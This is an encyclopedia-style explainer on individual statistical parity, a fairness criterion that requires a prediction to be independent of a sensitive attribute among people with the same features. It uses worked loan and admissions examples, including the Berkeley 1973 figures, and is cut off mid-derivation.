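# Individual statistical parity: applying group parity to people with the same features

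## Background: predictions, sensitive attributes and parity between groups

Individual statistical parity is a criterion in algorithmic fairness, a field that tries to state precisely when an automated decision discriminates. A rule for making predictions or decisions about people satisfies the criterion when, among people who share all their other recorded features, its output is statistically independent of a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Kamishima (2023), in *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness*, named the criterion and offered it as a mathematical statement of the old ethical principle of treating like cases alike. It modifies statistical parity, an older condition on whole groups.

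### A rule that scores applicants

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that receives too many mortgage applications to investigate each one. The bank trains a model on past cases to predict which applicants will repay on time, and its staff investigate only the applications that the model marks as promising. The model's inputs are each applicant's age group, education level, income category and marital status.

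Four symbols describe this arrangement. S is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic whose influence on the prediction is in question. In the bank's case it is age group, with S = 1 for young workers and S = 0 for experienced ones. X is the non-sensitive features, everything else on record about the applicant when the bank decides. Here these are education, income and marital status. Y is the outcome, equal to 1 if the applicant repays on time and 0 otherwise. Ŷ, pronounced "Y hat", is the prediction, equal to 1 if the model marks the application as promising and 0 otherwise. The bank has to act on Ŷ because it will not learn Y for years.

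S can have more than two values. An analyst who cares about both sex and race can treat the pair as a single attribute, with one value for each combination. The mathematics does not determine what belongs in S. One possible basis for the choice is the law, which in the United States protects categories that include race, sex, religion and disability. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the choice of S determines which groups an analysis covers and what conclusions it can reach.

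Ŷ can also be a number instead of a yes or a no. Many rules first compute a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and then accept everyone above a threshold. Other rules involve chance. For example, a lottery gives each applicant a probability of acceptance.

### Statistical parity

Two uncertain quantities are independent when learning one of them gives no information about the other. Someone who hears that a die landed on six knows no more than before about a coin on the same table. The symbol for independence is ⊥, and statistical parity is the condition

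Ŷ ⊥ S.

For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, this amounts to

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1).

The vertical bar reads "given", so the left side is the proportion of group 0 that the rule accepts and the right side is the proportion of group 1. Put in words, the rule accepts the same share of each group. The literature also uses the names demographic parity and, simply, independence. Bargh and colleagues supply figures for a test set of 8,000 past applications whose outcomes the bank already knows:

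| Group | Applicants | Repaid on time | Accepted by the model | Accepted and repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers (S = 0) | 6,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Young workers (S = 1) | 2,000 | 200 | 600 | 60 |

The model accepts 1,800 of 6,000 experienced applicants and 600 of 2,000 young ones. Both shares are 30%, so statistical parity holds. The calculation doesn't use the repayment columns, so an auditor could have done it on the day of the decisions. According to Bargh and colleagues, many legal and professional frameworks have adopted statistical parity because it needs no reliable record of outcomes, which is often missing in practice. It is also convenient to work with, because if a score has the same distribution in every group, any decision that applies one common threshold to the score also satisfies parity. Thresholds that differ by group may not preserve it.

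Real acceptance rates almost never match exactly, so Kamishima separates a criterion, the independence condition itself, from a measure, which quantifies how far a rule departs from that condition. American employment practice has long used a looser version of parity. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, trace it to guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission introduced in 1978. Under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb, an employer may be liable if it hires from one group at less than four fifths of the rate for another. An employer that hires 30% of the applicants in one group could thus hire as few as 24% in the other without falling below the threshold. Courts have made similar comparisons. Kamishima (2026), in *Impossibility between Fairness Criteria in Machine Learning*, connects statistical parity with the "gross statistical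 disparity" of *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), which compared a group's share of the workforce with its share of a wider population.

### Conditional independence and two further group criteria

Quantities that vary together in a whole population may be unrelated within each part of it. Schoolchildren with bigger shoes tend to read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Among children of the same age, the connection should vanish. Shoe size and reading ability are then conditionally independent given age. In general, U ⊥ V | W means that U and V are independent among the cases that share any particular value of W. Equivalently, P(U | V, W) = P(U | W), which means that once W is known, learning V adds no information about U.

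Conditioning can also make independent variables dependent. Two fair coins land independently, but among the throws where both show the same face, the result of one determines the result of the other. So independence in the whole population and independence within its parts are different conditions, and neither implies the other.

Two widely used group criteria are conditional independence statements. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, Ŷ ⊥ S | Y, which requires the rule to accept the same share of each group among people who will repay, and likewise among people who will not. Sufficiency, Y ⊥ S | Ŷ, reverses the roles of outcome and prediction. It requires accepted applicants to repay at the same rate in every group, and likewise for rejected applicants.

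The bank's model satisfies equalized odds. Among applicants who repaid, it accepts 600 of the 2,000 experienced ones and 60 of the 200 young ones, which is 30% in each case. It also accepts 30% of those in each group who did not repay. It fails sufficiency badly, since a third of the accepted experienced applicants repaid and only a tenth of the accepted young ones did. The model is also useless for predicting repayment, because it accepts applicants at the same rate whether or not they repaid, as random selection would.

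Some algebra shows why a model that meets both statistical parity and equalized odds on this data has to be so poor. Write p₀ and p₁ for the shares of the two groups that repay, known as their base rates. Under equalized odds, the rule accepts some share t of repayers and some share f of non-repayers, and both shares are the same in each group. Group s then has an overall acceptance rate of p<sub>s</sub>t + (1 − p<sub>s</sub>)f, and the gap between the two groups is

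(p₀ − p₁)(t − f).

Statistical parity requires this gap to be zero. This happens only if the groups repay at the same rate or if t = f, which means the prediction carries no information about repayment. Bargh and colleagues reach the same result. The bank's base rates are 33% and 10%, so parity requires t = f.

Statistical parity and sufficiency conflict even more directly. A group's base rate is the average of the repayment rates among its accepted and rejected members, weighted by the proportions accepted and rejected. Sufficiency makes each of these rates the same across groups, and parity does the same for the weights. A rule that satisfies both therefore requires equal base rates, so no rule can satisfy both when the base rates differ.

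The choice between criteria was at the center of a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool for estimating the risk that a criminal defendant will offend again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged African American defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, a violation of equalized odds. The developer replied that the tool satisfied a form of sufficiency.

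### What group averages leave out

Statistical parity fixes the share of each group that a rule accepts, but not which members it accepts. Suppose the bank accepts 1,800 of the 2,000 experienced applicants who would repay, then fills its quota of 600 young applicants entirely from the 1,800 who would default. Both acceptance rates are still 30%, but the bank has rejected all 200 young applicants who would repay.

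Hardt and colleagues made this objection in general form, and added that the pattern can arise without ill will when the designers of a rule have little data about one of the groups. In an example from *Classification*, a company hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The people hired carelessly perform worse, so their group acquires a bad record that seems to justify treating its members worse in future. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) had already described a deliberate version, called a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a decision maker picks unqualified members of a group to build a case against the group.

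Dwork and colleagues gave two more cases in which parity holds but the outcome is "blatantly unfair" from an individual's point of view. In the first, the most talented students of a minority culture go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the reverse is true in the majority culture. An employer who ignores group membership and looks for talent among finance students will get the strongest candidates of the majority and the weakest of the minority, possibly in perfect proportion. In the second case, an advertiser shows a product to both groups at equal rates, but selects likely buyers in one group and very unlikely buyers in the other. Both outcomes are possible because parity for a whole group does not guarantee anything about smaller sets of people within it.

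Another complaint is that parity rules out too much. A bank with perfect foresight would accept exactly the applicants who repay, 33% of the experienced and 10% of the young, and so would violate parity. Hardt and colleagues argue that predictions that match what happens can hardly count as discriminatory. The strength of this argument depends on the outcome being predicted. *Classification* also stresses that the outcomes designers choose to predict often reflect existing inequality and injustice, in which case a perfect prediction reproduces them.

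The bank's scheme for filling its quota violates equalized odds, since it accepts 90% of experienced repayers and none of the young ones. But equalized odds still compares only averages over everyone in a group who has the same outcome. Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint distribution of outcome, prediction and sensitive attribute. X does not appear in the formulas for statistical parity, equalized odds or sufficiency. A bank could therefore give opposite answers to two applicants with identical education, income and marital status because one is young and the other is not, then offset that difference elsewhere so that the group figures still balance. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), a paper on sequential decisions such as hiring, likewise argues that group criteria cannot detect unfairness to an individual because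 they disregard every attribute except the sensitive ones.

### Like cases alike

The young applicant in the last example can object that someone with the same file got the loan, which acceptance rates don't show. This objection rests on the principle that like cases should be treated alike, usually credited to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the dominant view of equality from Plato and Aristotle until the eighteenth century. In *Book 5* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes just distribution as a relation among at least four terms: two people and the two shares they receive. He holds that awards should follow merit, and that quarrels begin when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. For the bank, the four terms are two applicants and two decisions.

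The maxim leaves open what makes two cases alike, and philosophers dispute whether following it is enough for fairness, but it does shift the comparison from groups to individual people. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) sorts fairness criteria into group and individual ones, and reports that individual criteria have been used much less in practice, largely because it is hard to specify which people count as similar. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) defines group fairness as parity in acceptance rates across demographic groups, and individual fairness as consistent treatment of people who have the same value of a relevant attribute. These definitions suit discrete records such as the bank's.

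Researchers have formalized the maxim in two ways. Dwork and colleagues compare people in pairs and require that the predictions for two people differ by no more than the distance between those people. Kamishima starts from statistical parity, a group criterion, and conditions it on the features X.

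## How conditioning on features produces the criterion, and what it demands

### From one population to many cells

Statistical parity compares the groups once, across everyone the rule judges. Kamishima's step is to make the same comparison separately for every combination of non-sensitive features. Write x for one such combination, for instance a university degree, a middle income and no spouse. The applicants who share it form a cell. Statistical parity inside that cell means that the prediction and the sensitive attribute are independent among those applicants:

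Pr[Ŷ, S | x] = Pr[Ŷ | x] Pr[S | x].

The left side is the share of the cell that belongs to a given group and also receives a given prediction. The right side multiplies the share that receives the prediction by the share that belongs to the group. By the definition of conditional probability, the left side also equals Pr[Ŷ | S, x] Pr[S | x]. Dividing both sides by Pr[S | x], which is possible wherever the group has members in the cell, leaves

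Pr[Ŷ | S, x] = Pr[Ŷ | x].

Once x is known, the applicant's group gives no further information about Ŷ. Requiring this at every x gives Ŷ ⊥ S | X, which is individual statistical parity. In slides for a September 2023 workshop in Singapore, Kamishima condensed the derivation into a diagram that goes from Ŷ ⊥ S to Ŷ ⊥ S | X, with the words "conditioned by X".

The accompanying paper works in the other direction, from the maxim about like cases to the formula. Kamishima argues that the maxim tacitly means "alike, leaving the sensitive attribute aside". Without that proviso, the maxim would let a bank treat a young applicant and an experienced one differently because their age groups differ. With it, people who share x are like cases, and the equation above expresses what it means to treat them alike. Most of the moral content comes from this proviso, which excludes the sensitive attribute but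 lets every other difference count. Two applicants whose recorded incomes differ by one euro are therefore unlike cases, and the formula does not compare them.

The word "individual" in the criterion's name depends on a further assumption. Kamishima takes x to contain all the relevant information about a person except the sensitive part, so that x can serve as "a representation of the individual" and parity at x counts as parity for that individual. A single applicant belongs to only one group, so the comparison is between people in different groups who have the same record. Two applicants with the same education, income and marital status may still differ in their savings or reliability, but the criterion treats them as having the same features if the bank never recorded those things.

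Comparing people with the same features is attractive because, as *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) observes, if people differ only in a protected attribute, that attribute must be responsible for any difference in their outcomes. The paper also notes that measures of fairness become more individual as the analyst conditions on more information. Statistical parity conditions on nothing and individual statistical parity conditions on all of X, so they are at opposite ends of that range for a given set of records. But the argument that the attribute is responsible depends on the records being complete, because an unrecorded difference between two applicants could also explain their different results.

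Kamishima classifies the criterion as "association-based", meaning that it describes how quantities vary together in a population. Some other criteria concern what would have happened to a person if their sensitive attribute had been different, which requires a causal model. Individual statistical parity requires only the joint distribution of S, X and Ŷ. Like ordinary statistical parity, it doesn't require a record of outcomes.

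Kamishima stresses that designers can therefore work toward the criterion at any stage of building a rule. They can transform the data before training, add a constraint to the training, or adjust the predictions of a finished model. Kamishima contrasts this with the approach of Dwork and colleagues, which the paper interprets as transforming data before prediction.

### A loan example

Suppose a lender records one non-sensitive feature, a credit score that is either high or low. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 80% of applicants have high scores, compared with 30% in group B. The lender approves 90% of high-scoring applicants and 20% of low-scoring applicants in each group.

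| Cell | Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | A | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| High score | B | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Low score | A | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Low score | B | 700 | 140 | 20% |

The criterion holds in both cells. The lender approves 990 of the 1,100 applicants in the high-score cell, or 90%. This rate is Pr[Ŷ = 1 | x], and each group in the cell has the same rate. In the low-score cell, the lender approves 180 of 900 applicants, or 20%, and again both groups have that rate. The product form gives the same answer. In the high-score cell, 720 of the 1,100 applicants, about 65%, are approved members of group A. Group A makes up about 73% of the cell, and 90% of 73% is also about 65%.

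Individual statistical parity therefore holds, even though the lender approves 76% of group A and only 41% of group B overall. The sizes of the groups within each cell do not affect the result, because Pr[S | x] cancels in the derivation. If only a tenth of group A had high scores, the same approval rates within each cell would still satisfy the criterion.

Now suppose the lender redistributes some approvals. Among high scorers, it approves 760 from group A and 230 from group B. Among low scorers, it approves nobody from group A and 180 from group B. The lender still approves 990 high scorers and 180 low scorers, and still approves 760 members of group A and 410 of group B, so a report that gave approvals by score and by group, but not by both together, would not change. Yet the criterion now fails at both score levels, because a high scorer has a 95% chance of approval in group A and a 77%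 chance in group B, while a low scorer has no chance in group A and a 26% chance in group B.

*On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) defines an approximate version for data that do not match exactly. It allows the distributions for any two groups in a cell to differ by at most a chosen amount ε. If the auditor measures the difference by approval rates, the rearranged loans would pass only if ε were at least about 26 percentage points.

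### What has to match inside a cell

For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the criterion is one equation for each cell that contains both groups. A bank that records three levels of education, four income categories and two kinds of marital status has 24 cells and so up to 24 equations, whereas statistical parity has only one. With more than two groups, all the groups present in a cell must have the same acceptance rate.

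In the July 2026 talk, Kamishima illustrates the requirement by dividing each cell into its groups and drawing a line in each group between accepted and rejected members. A gap between the groups' lines within a cell indicates an unfair decision.

If Ŷ is a number, its whole distribution has to match, not just its average. Suppose a lender quotes an interest rate of 6% to every member of group A in some cell, and in the same cell quotes 4% to half the members of group B and 8% to the other half. The average quote is 6% in both groups, but knowing an applicant's group still helps predict the quote, because only members of group B can receive 4% or 8%.

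Two people with the same features may still get different results. If the lender approves 90% of high scorers by lottery, a member of group A and a member of group B with the same high score have the same chance of approval, but one may win while the other loses. With independent draws, this happens to 18% of such pairs and to 32% of pairs with low scores. Dwork and colleagues similarly define a classifier as a rule that assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes and then draws from it, and their condition, like Kamishima's, applies to the distributions.

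The criterion is stricter for a deterministic rule than for a randomized one. If a rule computes its answer from X and S alone, everyone in the same group and cell receives the same answer, and parity within the cell requires that answer to be the same for every group present. Two loan applicants with identical files must therefore both be approved or both be refused, which is how most people would understand equal treatment of equals.

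Designers also need to decide whether Ŷ is the model's score or the decision based on it, because only one of them may satisfy the criterion. Suppose a model gives everyone in a cell a repayment probability of 0.6 if they belong to group A and 0.9 if they belong to group B. These scores violate the criterion, but if the bank approves anyone above 0.5, it approves everyone in the cell, so its decisions satisfy it. As with ordinary statistical parity, if the scores satisfy the criterion, decisions made with a common threshold do too. Ritov and colleagues note that any further processing of a prediction preserves this kind of parity, so the threshold can even vary from cell to cell, as long as it does not depend on group.

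Treating the model's probabilities as its decisions can make a system less fair. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, studied methods that aimed at ordinary statistical parity. Some of these methods assumed that a model assigns people to classes at random according to its estimated probabilities, although the finished system chose the likelier class. When the researchers adjusted two methods to equalize the systems' actual decisions, fairness improved drastically. Their experiments did not test parity within cells, but a designer who wants it must also choose whether to equalize probabilities or decisions.

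### What the criterion leaves free

Each of the criterion's equations applies to a single cell, and none relates one cell to another. The lender in the example could reverse its policy, approving 20% of high scorers and 90% of low scorers in both groups, and still satisfy the criterion. A policy of accepting applicants with low and high incomes and refusing everyone in the middle would also satisfy it. Individual statistical parity does not require a rule to be accurate or to favor better applicants, and it does not limit how much treatment may differ between two cells that are only slightly different.

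A lender could use this freedom against a group. Dwork and colleagues describe a population that is 10% minority and divided into two clusters by credit score. The lower cluster contains nine tenths of the minority and an equal number of people from the majority. A lender shows one advertisement to each cluster. If it replaces the lower cluster's advertisement with a hostile message meant to drive customers away, it puts off 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority. If the two clusters are the cells, the criterion still holds perfectly, since everyone in the lower cluster sees the same message. Dwork and colleagues present the case as a difficulty for their own condition, which also lets the lender treat the two clusters differently when the distance between them is large.

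The criterion also places no constraint on a cell that contains only one group. The equation Pr[Ŷ | S, x] = Pr[Ŷ | x] holds automatically for the group that is present, and the left side is undefined for any absent group because there is no one to compute it over. If none of the bank's young applicants has a top income, the bank can treat experienced applicants with top incomes in any way without violating the criterion.

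A small published example contains cells of both kinds. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, imagine three classifiers that decide whether police should stop a pedestrian on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. The sensitive attribute is gender, and the two other features are a suspicious bulge in the clothing and proximity to a crime scene. There are three men and three women, who fall into four cells:

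| Bulge | Near crime scene | People in the cell | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One man, one woman | Stops both | Stops the man only | Stops both |
| Yes | No | One man, one woman | Stops both | Stops both | Stops the woman only |
| No | Yes | One man | Stops him | Does not stop him | Stops him |
| No | No | One woman | Does not stop her | Stops her | Does not stop her |

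Classifier 1 satisfies individual statistical parity, and the other two violate it, each in one cell. The last two rows don't affect this result. Classifier 2 fails only because of the first row, and would have passed if it had stopped both people there. It would have passed even though it stops a woman with no bulge who is nowhere near a crime scene and does not stop a man near one, which looks like a clear case of bias against women. With six people and two features, half the cells already contain a single gender, and nearly empty cells become much more common as the number of features grows.

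Zafar and colleagues use the example to explain "disparate treatment", a term from anti-discrimination law for decisions that change with a person's sensitive attribute. They define its absence as P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x), where z is the sensitive attribute. Kamishima later derived the same equation from the maxim about like cases. The formula was therefore in use before 2023, and Kamishima's contribution was to present it as statistical parity for individuals and name it accordingly. Zafar and colleagues also describe disparate treatment in words, as different outputs for people whose non-sensitive features are the same "or similar". Their formula doesn't cover people whose features are only similar, and the three classifiers show how much it misses.

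### Comparison with blind rules

The simplest way to keep a sensitive attribute S from influencing a decision is to use a blind rule, which does not take S as an input. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the idea behind this, fairness through unawareness, as a requirement that sensitive attributes not explicitly influence either the decisions or the training of the model. The paper gives the example of an employer that removes gender and ethnicity from résumés.

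Every blind rule satisfies individual statistical parity, provided that any randomness it uses is independent of group among people with the same features. Such a rule can be written as Ŷ = f(X, U), where U is the source of randomness, such as a lottery number. For people with features x, the prediction is f(x, U), which can vary only with U. If U is independent of group among these people, the prediction is too.

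Kamishima's version of the proof uses probabilities. For any rule whatever,

Pr[Ŷ, X, S] = Pr[Ŷ | X, S] Pr[S | X] Pr[X].

Removing S from the model replaces the first factor on the right with Pr[Ŷ | X]. Dividing both sides by Pr[X] then gives Pr[Ŷ, S | X] = Pr[Ŷ | X] Pr[S | X], which is the product form of the criterion. Before the criterion had its name, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) used this argument in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* to characterize direct prejudice, their term for the use of a sensitive attribute in a prediction model. They observed that removing the attribute makes the prediction independent of it given X.

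The lender in the loan example could follow a blind rule. For each application, a computer draws a random whole number from 1 to 10. The lender approves a high-scoring applicant unless the number is 10, and a low-scoring applicant only if it is 1 or 2. In both groups, the approval probability is then 90% for high scorers and 20% for low scorers, though the actual rates among any 2,000 applicants would vary a little by chance.

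The proviso about chance matters when people take part in the decision. Suppose the lender replaces the random number with a loan officer's impression of the applicant at interview, and officers still reject only a tenth of high scorers. If they tend to form worse impressions of group B, the high scorers they reject will come disproportionately from that group. The criterion then fails, even though the written rule doesn't mention the sensitive attribute, because the impression is not independent of S and was not recorded as part of X.

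Individual statistical parity is therefore unusually easy to satisfy. An organization can delete one column from its data and train a model on the rest, without measuring or correcting anything. In the 2023 paper, Kamishima compares six criteria and labels this one "unaware" and the other five "aware". According to the 2026 talk, this is the only one of the main criteria it discusses that an organization can meet by hiding sensitive information. But to check the result, an auditor has to compare groups within a cell, which requires knowing who belongs to which group.

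Blindness is also a weak safeguard, so a criterion that every blind rule meets is weak too. Ritov and colleagues describe insurers that for decades charged drivers higher premiums in mostly minority neighborhoods. In a segregated city, a zip code is a good proxy for race. An insurer that sets premiums by zip code without using race still satisfies parity among drivers who share a zip code, and Ritov and colleagues call the requirement vacuous in such a case.

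In the July 2026 talk, Kamishima said that individual fairness "happens to coincide" with fairness through unawareness. Both have the formula Ŷ ⊥ S | X. But Kamishima also described unawareness as a ban on access to sensitive information, both when a model learns and when it makes predictions. The ban restricts procedure, and a rule can break it while still satisfying the formula.

A rule can use the sensitive attribute S and still satisfy the criterion if it does so only where everyone with the same features belongs to one group. Suppose a bank's software approves all applicants with top incomes except the young. If no young person with a top income has ever applied, everyone with a top income gets a loan, and the criterion holds. It would fail once young people with top incomes began to apply, even though the software hadn't changed. Ritov and colleagues define "functional blindness" in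 a way that doesn't depend on the population. For every possible value of the other features, the rule must give the same answer for every possible value of the sensitive attribute. The bank's software violates this definition even if no young person with a top income ever applies.

Another counterexample uses a coin toss and has both groups present in every cell. The bank tosses a fair coin for each applicant, approving experienced applicants on heads and young ones on tails. The bank needs to know the applicant's age group to interpret the toss, so the rule is not blind. Each applicant still has a 50% chance of approval, whatever their group and features, so the criterion holds in every cell. This requires a fair coin. If the coin landed on heads 90% of the time, the bank would approve 90% of experienced applicants and 10% of young ones.

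A designer might also use the sensitive attribute only during training, for example by comparing acceptance rates across groups and adjusting the weight on income until the rates are closer. The finished model takes only X as input, so it satisfies the criterion. It still violates the ban on access in Kamishima's definition of unawareness, because the designer used S during training.

Every rule that satisfies the criterion has a blind counterpart, which never consults S. At each x, the counterpart draws its prediction at random from Pr[Ŷ | x], the distribution that the original rule produces in that cell. For the same population, it yields the same joint distribution of S, X and Ŷ. Kamishima's statement is therefore correct in the sense that the two conditions coincide as descriptions of the pattern of predictions. The coin-tossing bank would generate the same statistics as a bank that approved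 applicants on heads regardless of group, and no one could tell the two apart from records of group, features and decisions, however many they had.

To find out whether a rule reads S, an auditor would have to inspect the software or experiment with it, for example by submitting an application twice and changing only the sensitive attribute. Benítez-Peña and colleagues report that some researchers define individual fairness through such pairs, requiring the prediction to stay the same or change by no more than a set amount. The experiment would expose the software that refuses young people with top incomes, because the auditor can invent an applicant whom the bank has never seen. It would expose the coin-tossing rule only if the auditor could hold the toss fixed, in which case changing the attribute would reverse every decision.

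## Why parity for individuals and parity for groups come apart

The lender in the loan example treats applicants with the same credit score equally, yet approves 76% of group A and 41% of group B. The rates differ because most of group A has high scores and most of group B has low ones. A short calculation separates this source of inequality from unequal treatment of applicants with the same score.

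### Two parts of a group gap

Write p(x, s) for the approval rate of group s in cell x, and P(x | s) for the share of group s that falls in that cell. A group's overall approval rate is the sum of p(x, s)P(x | s) over all cells. Subtract group 0's total from group 1's, then add and subtract Σ p(x, 0)P(x | 1). The gap becomes

Σ [p(x, 1) − p(x, 0)] P(x | 1) + Σ p(x, 0) [P(x | 1) − P(x | 0)].

The first sum, the within-cell part, compares how the rule treats the two groups inside each cell. The second, the composition part, compares how the groups are spread across the cells. Individual statistical parity makes p(x, 1) equal p(x, 0) for every x, so it removes the within-cell part but not the composition part.

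For the lender, with A as group 1, the within-cell part is zero. The composition part is 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.3) + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.7) = 0.35, which is the whole gap of 35 percentage points.

Economists call this calculation the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, after two 1973 papers, and often apply it to the difference between men's and women's wages. They usually call the composition part "explained" and the within-cell part "unexplained", while *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) uses the terms "composition effect" and "structure effect". Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders brought a similar distinction into machine learning in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*. They objected that existing techniques were designed to remove the whole difference between groups, including any part that an attribute such as education level could explain.

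The split depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. The formula above weights the within-cell differences by group 1's mix of cells, but group 0's mix would work equally well, provided the composition part then uses group 1's approval rates. For the lender's redistributed loans, which favored group A among high scorers (95% to 77%) and group B among low scorers (26% to none), this choice reverses the direction of the within-cell part. It is 9.5 points in A's favor with A's mix as the weights and 12.5 points in B's favor with B's mix, because each group does better in the cell that contains most of its own members.

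Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found such reversals in hospital data. Among intensive care patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition at admission accounted for 2.1 points of the gap. With men as the reference group, the same differences appeared to lower men's mortality by 0.7 points, though this figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, switching the reference group changed the sign of the explained part of the gap, the unexplained part, or both in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a pretrained transformer. Most of these changes were not statistically significant.

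When individual statistical parity holds exactly, this problem disappears. Every within-cell difference is zero, so the whole gap is composition under either choice.

### Closing the gap, and hiding a violation

Suppose the lender raises group B's approval rate to 76% without changing how it treats group A. It can do this by approving all 300 of group B's high scorers and 460 of its 700 low scorers (about 66%), for a total of 760 approvals. Statistical parity now holds, but individual statistical parity fails in both cells. High scorers have a 90% chance of approval in group A and a 100% chance in group B, while low scorers have a 20% chance in group A and a 66% chance in group B. The composition part still favors group A by 17 points, and the within-cell part now favors group B by the same amount.

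The lender could limit the violation to low scorers by keeping approval rates for high scorers unchanged and approving 70% of group B's low scorers. It could not avoid a violation, because applying group A's rates to group B's applicants gives group B an overall approval rate of 41%.

Statistical parity can also hold because unequal treatment of people with one set of features offsets unequal treatment of people with another. For example, suppose half of a second lender's applicants in each group have high scores. The lender approves 90% of high scorers in group A and 70% in group B, but 30% of low scorers in group A and 50% in group B. Both groups have a 60% approval rate, even though at each score level their approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. Ritov and colleagues note that group parity permits such disparities as long as they "cancel out" on average. They think such cancellation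 is rare in practice.

### The Berkeley admissions figures

Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are the best-known real example of a gap that comes from composition. For the fall of 1973, the university admitted about 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and 35% of its 4,321 female applicants. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975) that it had admitted 277 fewer women than it would have if it had admitted both sexes at the same rate, a shortfall very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

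Individual departments made most of the decisions, so the researchers looked for the ones responsible for the shortfall of 277 women. Of the 101 departments, 85 had female applicants and had rejected at least one applicant. Four of these admitted significantly fewer women than expected, but their combined shortfall was only 26, which left most of the 277 unexplained. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64.

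The shortfall in women admitted arose because women tended to apply to departments that admitted a smaller share of applicants of either sex. They made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues recalculated the expected number of women department by department, multiplying each department's overall admission rate by its number of female applicants. This gave a total of 1,433. The university had admitted 1,493 women, 60 more than expected.

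Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications:

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
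| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| Total | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

The gap between the totals is about 14 points in men's favor, allowing for rounding. Weighting by the men's applications gives a within-cell part of 7 points in women's favor and a composition part of 21 points in men's. Weighting by the women's applications gives a within-cell part very close to zero, so composition accounts for the entire gap. The two results differ mainly because of department A, which favored women by 20 points but received 31% of the men's applications and only 6% of the women's. Freedman and colleagues weight both sexes' admission rates by the departments' total applications, which gives 39% for men and 43% for women. None of the three calculations indicates that these departments as a whole favored men over women who had applied to the same department.

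Statisticians call this kind of change between the parts and the whole Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) reports that a search for the court's opinion in the Berkeley case found that there had been no lawsuit, although retellings often say that somebody sued the university.

The Berkeley figures do not establish individual statistical parity, because each cell is a whole department, and applicants to the same department differ in their grades, test scores and much else. Bickel and colleagues had to assume that the men and women applying to a given department were equally qualified. The surplus of 60 women is also a sum over departments, so it could conceal biases in opposite directions. They illustrate this with two imaginary departments. "Machismatics" has 400 male and 200 female applicants and admits 250 men and 50 women, which is 50 women too few.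 "Social warfare" has 150 male and 450 female applicants and admits 200 women and no men, which is 50 women too many, so the pooled figure is zero.

Bickel and colleagues also saw the composition part as harmful. They wrote that upbringing and schooling steered women toward fields that were more crowded, had less funding and often led to poorer jobs. Mathematics was one of the main filters, because many departments that were easier to enter required more of it. A university can therefore treat its applicants evenly and still pass on an inequality that arose years earlier. Individual statistical parity applies only to the university's own decisions.

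### Whether both criteria can hold at once

In the July 2026 talk, Kamishima said that neither AI nor humans can satisfy both fairness through unawareness and statistical parity, so "we must select one". Kamishima argued that if Ŷ ⊥ S | X holds, statistical parity requires either S ⊥ X or Ŷ ⊥ X. Kamishima called the first unrealistic, because designers do not control how features vary with sex or race and X usually has many dimensions, and the second meaningless, because a prediction independent of every feature is a random guess.

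Either condition is certainly sufficient. When individual statistical parity holds, both groups have the same approval rate p(x) in each cell, and the gap reduces to

Σ p(x) [P(x | 1) − P(x | 0)].

If S ⊥ X, the groups have the same mix of cells and every bracket is zero. If Ŷ ⊥ X, p(x) is the same in every cell, and the brackets add up to zero because each group's shares add up to one.

The harder question is whether one of the two conditions is necessary. It is when X is a single yes-or-no feature. With only high and low scores, the sum becomes

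[p(high) − p(low)] × [P(high | 1) − P(high | 0)].

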